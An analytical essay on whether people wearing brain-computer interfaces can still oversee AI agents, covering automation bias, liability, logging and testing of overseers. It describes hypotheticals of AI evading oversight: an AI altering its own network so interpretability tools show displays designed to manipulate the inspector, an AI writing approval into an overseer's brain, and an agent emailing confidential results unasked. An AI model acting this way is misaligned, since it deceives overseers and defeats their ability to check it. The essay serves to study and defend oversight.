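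Expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not reliably. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

The awareness that Article 14 calls for may solve only part of the problem. In a later experiment by Skitka's group, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow bad advice but no better at noticing problems the aid had missed.

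A connected person may be more vulnerable than someone at a screen, because the AI's contribution can feel like their own. Evans and colleagues (2015) had people move a cursor with a BCI and altered the movement they saw. People generally felt less in control when the cursor's movement differed from what the decoder had read. But when the alteration corrected a badly controlled movement, they could feel very much in control, and even more so the larger the correction was. They seem to have felt in control because the result was what they wanted, even though the computer had supplied part of it.

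The headband has the same effect built in. Its language model fills gaps in a weak signal, and a good guess about what the worker wanted would probably feel to the worker like their own request. Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, call the result "agency erosion in translation". The decoder and then the language model can each distort what the person meant. The system might translate the same sign of frustration as a request for help, a wish to change tasks or a complaint about physical discomfort. The argument is conceptual, but the cursor experiment gives it some support by suggesting that users may not notice the distortion.

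Khajehnejad and colleagues report that users adapt to decoders too, changing their neural strategies in response to how a decoder behaves, which can improve its performance. This helps someone who only wants to communicate, but an overseer could gradually learn to have the reactions that the system handles well and pay less attention to doubts it can't decode.

Software already finishes people's sentences, and they keep their judgement if they read each sentence before sending it. The headband's auto-send removes this step.

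### Reading and writing under the test

| Part of the test | Interface that only reads | Interface that also writes |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Much the same as at a keyboard | Possibly better, if the AI can convey its reasoning as well as its conclusions |
| Independent judgement | At risk from automation bias | Also at risk from direct influence on the brain |
| Time | Faster objections, but also faster actions | Possibly faster intake as well |
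| Power to stop | Intact, if a separate control halts the agents | Depends on the person still wanting to stop |
| Accountability | Possible, if records separate commands from guesses | Doubtful, if the AI helped to produce the approval |

A reading band can pass the test, though auto-send makes this harder. The worker still sees the agents' output on a screen and can check it like anyone else's work. Taking off the band is easy, but it wouldn't stop agents already running, so the worker also needs an ordinary stop button.

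niplav agrees that an AI with read-only access couldn't take over a person's brain directly, though it would learn about human psychology more quickly. It could also manipulate the person by other routes. Researchers inspect AI systems with tools that display what is happening inside a neural network. niplav imagines an AI that understands these tools and changes its own network so that they show something designed to influence the person looking. This could happen to somebody at a keyboard too, but an AI that could read the person's reactions would find out faster which displays worked.

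Writing to the brain could improve understanding if it let people absorb an AI's reasoning faster. In Bashkansky's 2035 scene, though, the brain receives glimpses of websites and "flashes of intuition". An intuition comes without the steps that led to it, so an overseer may feel sure that a plan is right but have no way to check it.

The greater danger is to independent judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails the tracing condition to a brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons rather than their own. An AI that could write approval into an overseer's brain would put the overseer in the same position. Even harmless-looking stimulation could interfere, since a closed-loop system that calmed the worker might also remove the irritation that would have alerted them to a bad paragraph or plan.

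Some writing to the brain would be compatible with oversight. A device might warn its user with a flash in the corner of their vision, like a phone notification. The user would know where the flash came from and could ignore it. Oversight depends mainly on whether people can tell the AI's contribution from their own thoughts.

Merger aims to remove the distinction between the person and the AI. Musk wants an AI that is no longer "other", but to judge an AI's proposals, an overseer has to be able to treat them as somebody else's. A supporter could answer that a merged agent needs no overseer, just as nobody oversees their own cortex. This answer works only if the AI already shares the person's goals, and oversight exists for cases where it might not.

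### Who authorised the passing thought?

Suppose the agent that updated a plot because of the worker's passing thought about lunch also emails the plot, which contains confidential results, to the job candidate without anyone telling it to.

The worker did leave auto-send on, and people can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. Drunk drivers may be incapable of driving safely when they crash, but they are still to blame for drinking before driving. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the worker knew and could refuse. If the worker understood that passing thoughts would set agents to work and kept auto-send on for convenience, the worker bears much of the responsibility. If the employer insisted on auto-send and the maker advertised it as safe, the responsibility lies mainly with them.

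Courts would probably have to adapt existing rules to decoded commands. Criminal law generally requires a voluntary act, and a passing thought isn't one. In a civil case, anyone harmed by the leak would probably sue the employer, because employers are usually liable for what their staff do at work. Blaming the software is unlikely to help the employer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

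The employer might then try to recover its losses from the headband's maker. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it compensates individuals for injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. It doesn't cover a company's leaked results, so the employer would have to rely on its contract with the maker.

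Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, someone who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's automated system can often cancel the transaction if the system gave them no chance to correct it. By analogy, if a system acts on a worker's thought without asking for confirmation, whoever left out that step should bear the loss. That seems fair, because the maker and the employer can add the step, but the worker can't stop having thoughts.

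If the worker sends a message every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, spending two seconds to confirm each one would take 12 minutes. Confirming only the 5% that are hardest to undo would take six minutes, even if the worker spent 20 seconds on each of those 18 messages. The worker should confirm with a key press, because the decoder could misread a mental "yes" as easily as the original thought.

Even careful confirmation doesn't guarantee that a request was the worker's own. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. A worker might likewise approve and sincerely defend a request that a language model had invented.

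### Checking an overseer without reading their mind

If an overseer approves a plan that turns out badly, investigators may want to examine the overseer's brain recordings to learn whether the interface influenced the decision. But mental privacy exists to keep others from accessing those recordings. Neither Article 14 nor the neural-data laws address this conflict between verification and privacy, so the argument here is an inference from what each is meant to protect.

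The conflict is manageable for a reading band. The AI could influence the worker only through what it showed or told them, so a record of its output and the worker's messages would give investigators most of what they need. They would need the raw recordings only to tell whether a command came from the worker or from the decoder. Deleting those recordings soon after decoding protects the worker's privacy but may destroy evidence that would clear them of blame.

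The conflict between protecting an overseer's privacy and checking their independence gets much worse if the device can stimulate the brain as well as record from it. Investigators would need to know what the device did to the brain. Even without recordings of brain activity, a list of stimulation pulses could reveal when the overseer was tired, bored or anxious, because a closed-loop device chooses each pulse according to the person's current state. The overseer could give up all this privacy and still be unable to prove their independence, because nobody has shown that brain activity can reliably distinguish a person's own judgement from one that a device helped to produce.

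Making neural inspection a condition of the job would also be coercive, and California's new workplace law would probably bar most employers from doing it with AI-based tools. Other professions are held accountable without it. Judges, for example, disclose their financial interests, explain their decisions and accept that a higher court may overturn them. Connected overseers could face similar outside checks.

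Logs kept by the worker would help with accountability. The worker's own computer could store the decoded messages, the agents' actions and, for a short time, the raw signals. The maker would receive only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. After an incident, the worker could release the relevant ten minutes instead of the whole day. But a log can't prevent harm, and an employer might press the worker to hand over everything. Logs would also be much less useful in the 2030 Bashkansky describes, when AI companies receive encoded thoughts that no human can read.

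An independent tester could measure an overseer's judgement directly by planting mistakes in an AI's plans and comparing how many the overseer caught with and without the interface. If the overseer caught 90% when disconnected and 80% when connected, the tester would need about 200 planted mistakes in each condition to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. That many tests would be feasible for routine work but not for rare decisions such as whether to release a new model. If the effects of stimulation persisted after disconnection, the overseer could do equally badly in both conditions and appear to pass.

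A second overseer with no interface avoids that problem. Article 14 of the AI Act already requires something similar for certain high-risk systems that identify people remotely by their biometrics. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the organisation using the system acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement and border control. If two overseers each miss 10% of mistakes independently, together they miss 1%. But two people who trust the same machine may miss the same things. In the Skitka group's later experiment, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to make automation-bias errors. The unconnected overseer would therefore need separate sources of information and would have to decide before hearing the connected one's view.

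This arrangement seems to undermine the case for merger. If an unconnected person can check the AI, people don't need to merge to control it, and if no unconnected person can, nobody can verify that the connected overseer is doing the job. The best reply is that checking is often easier than deciding. A connected overseer might choose among a thousand plans in a minute, and an unconnected one could spend a day examining the plan that mattered most. This would work as long as people without interfaces could follow the AI's reasoning given enough time, and OpenAI's proposal for relative limits would help preserve that ability.

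When a worker wears a band that only reads signals, confirmation of risky actions and a log that the worker controls are probably enough for ordinary office work. An overseer whose interface also sends signals to the brain could still be a useful and perhaps very fast adviser, but the authority to approve anything irreversible should stay with someone whose brain the AI cannot reach.
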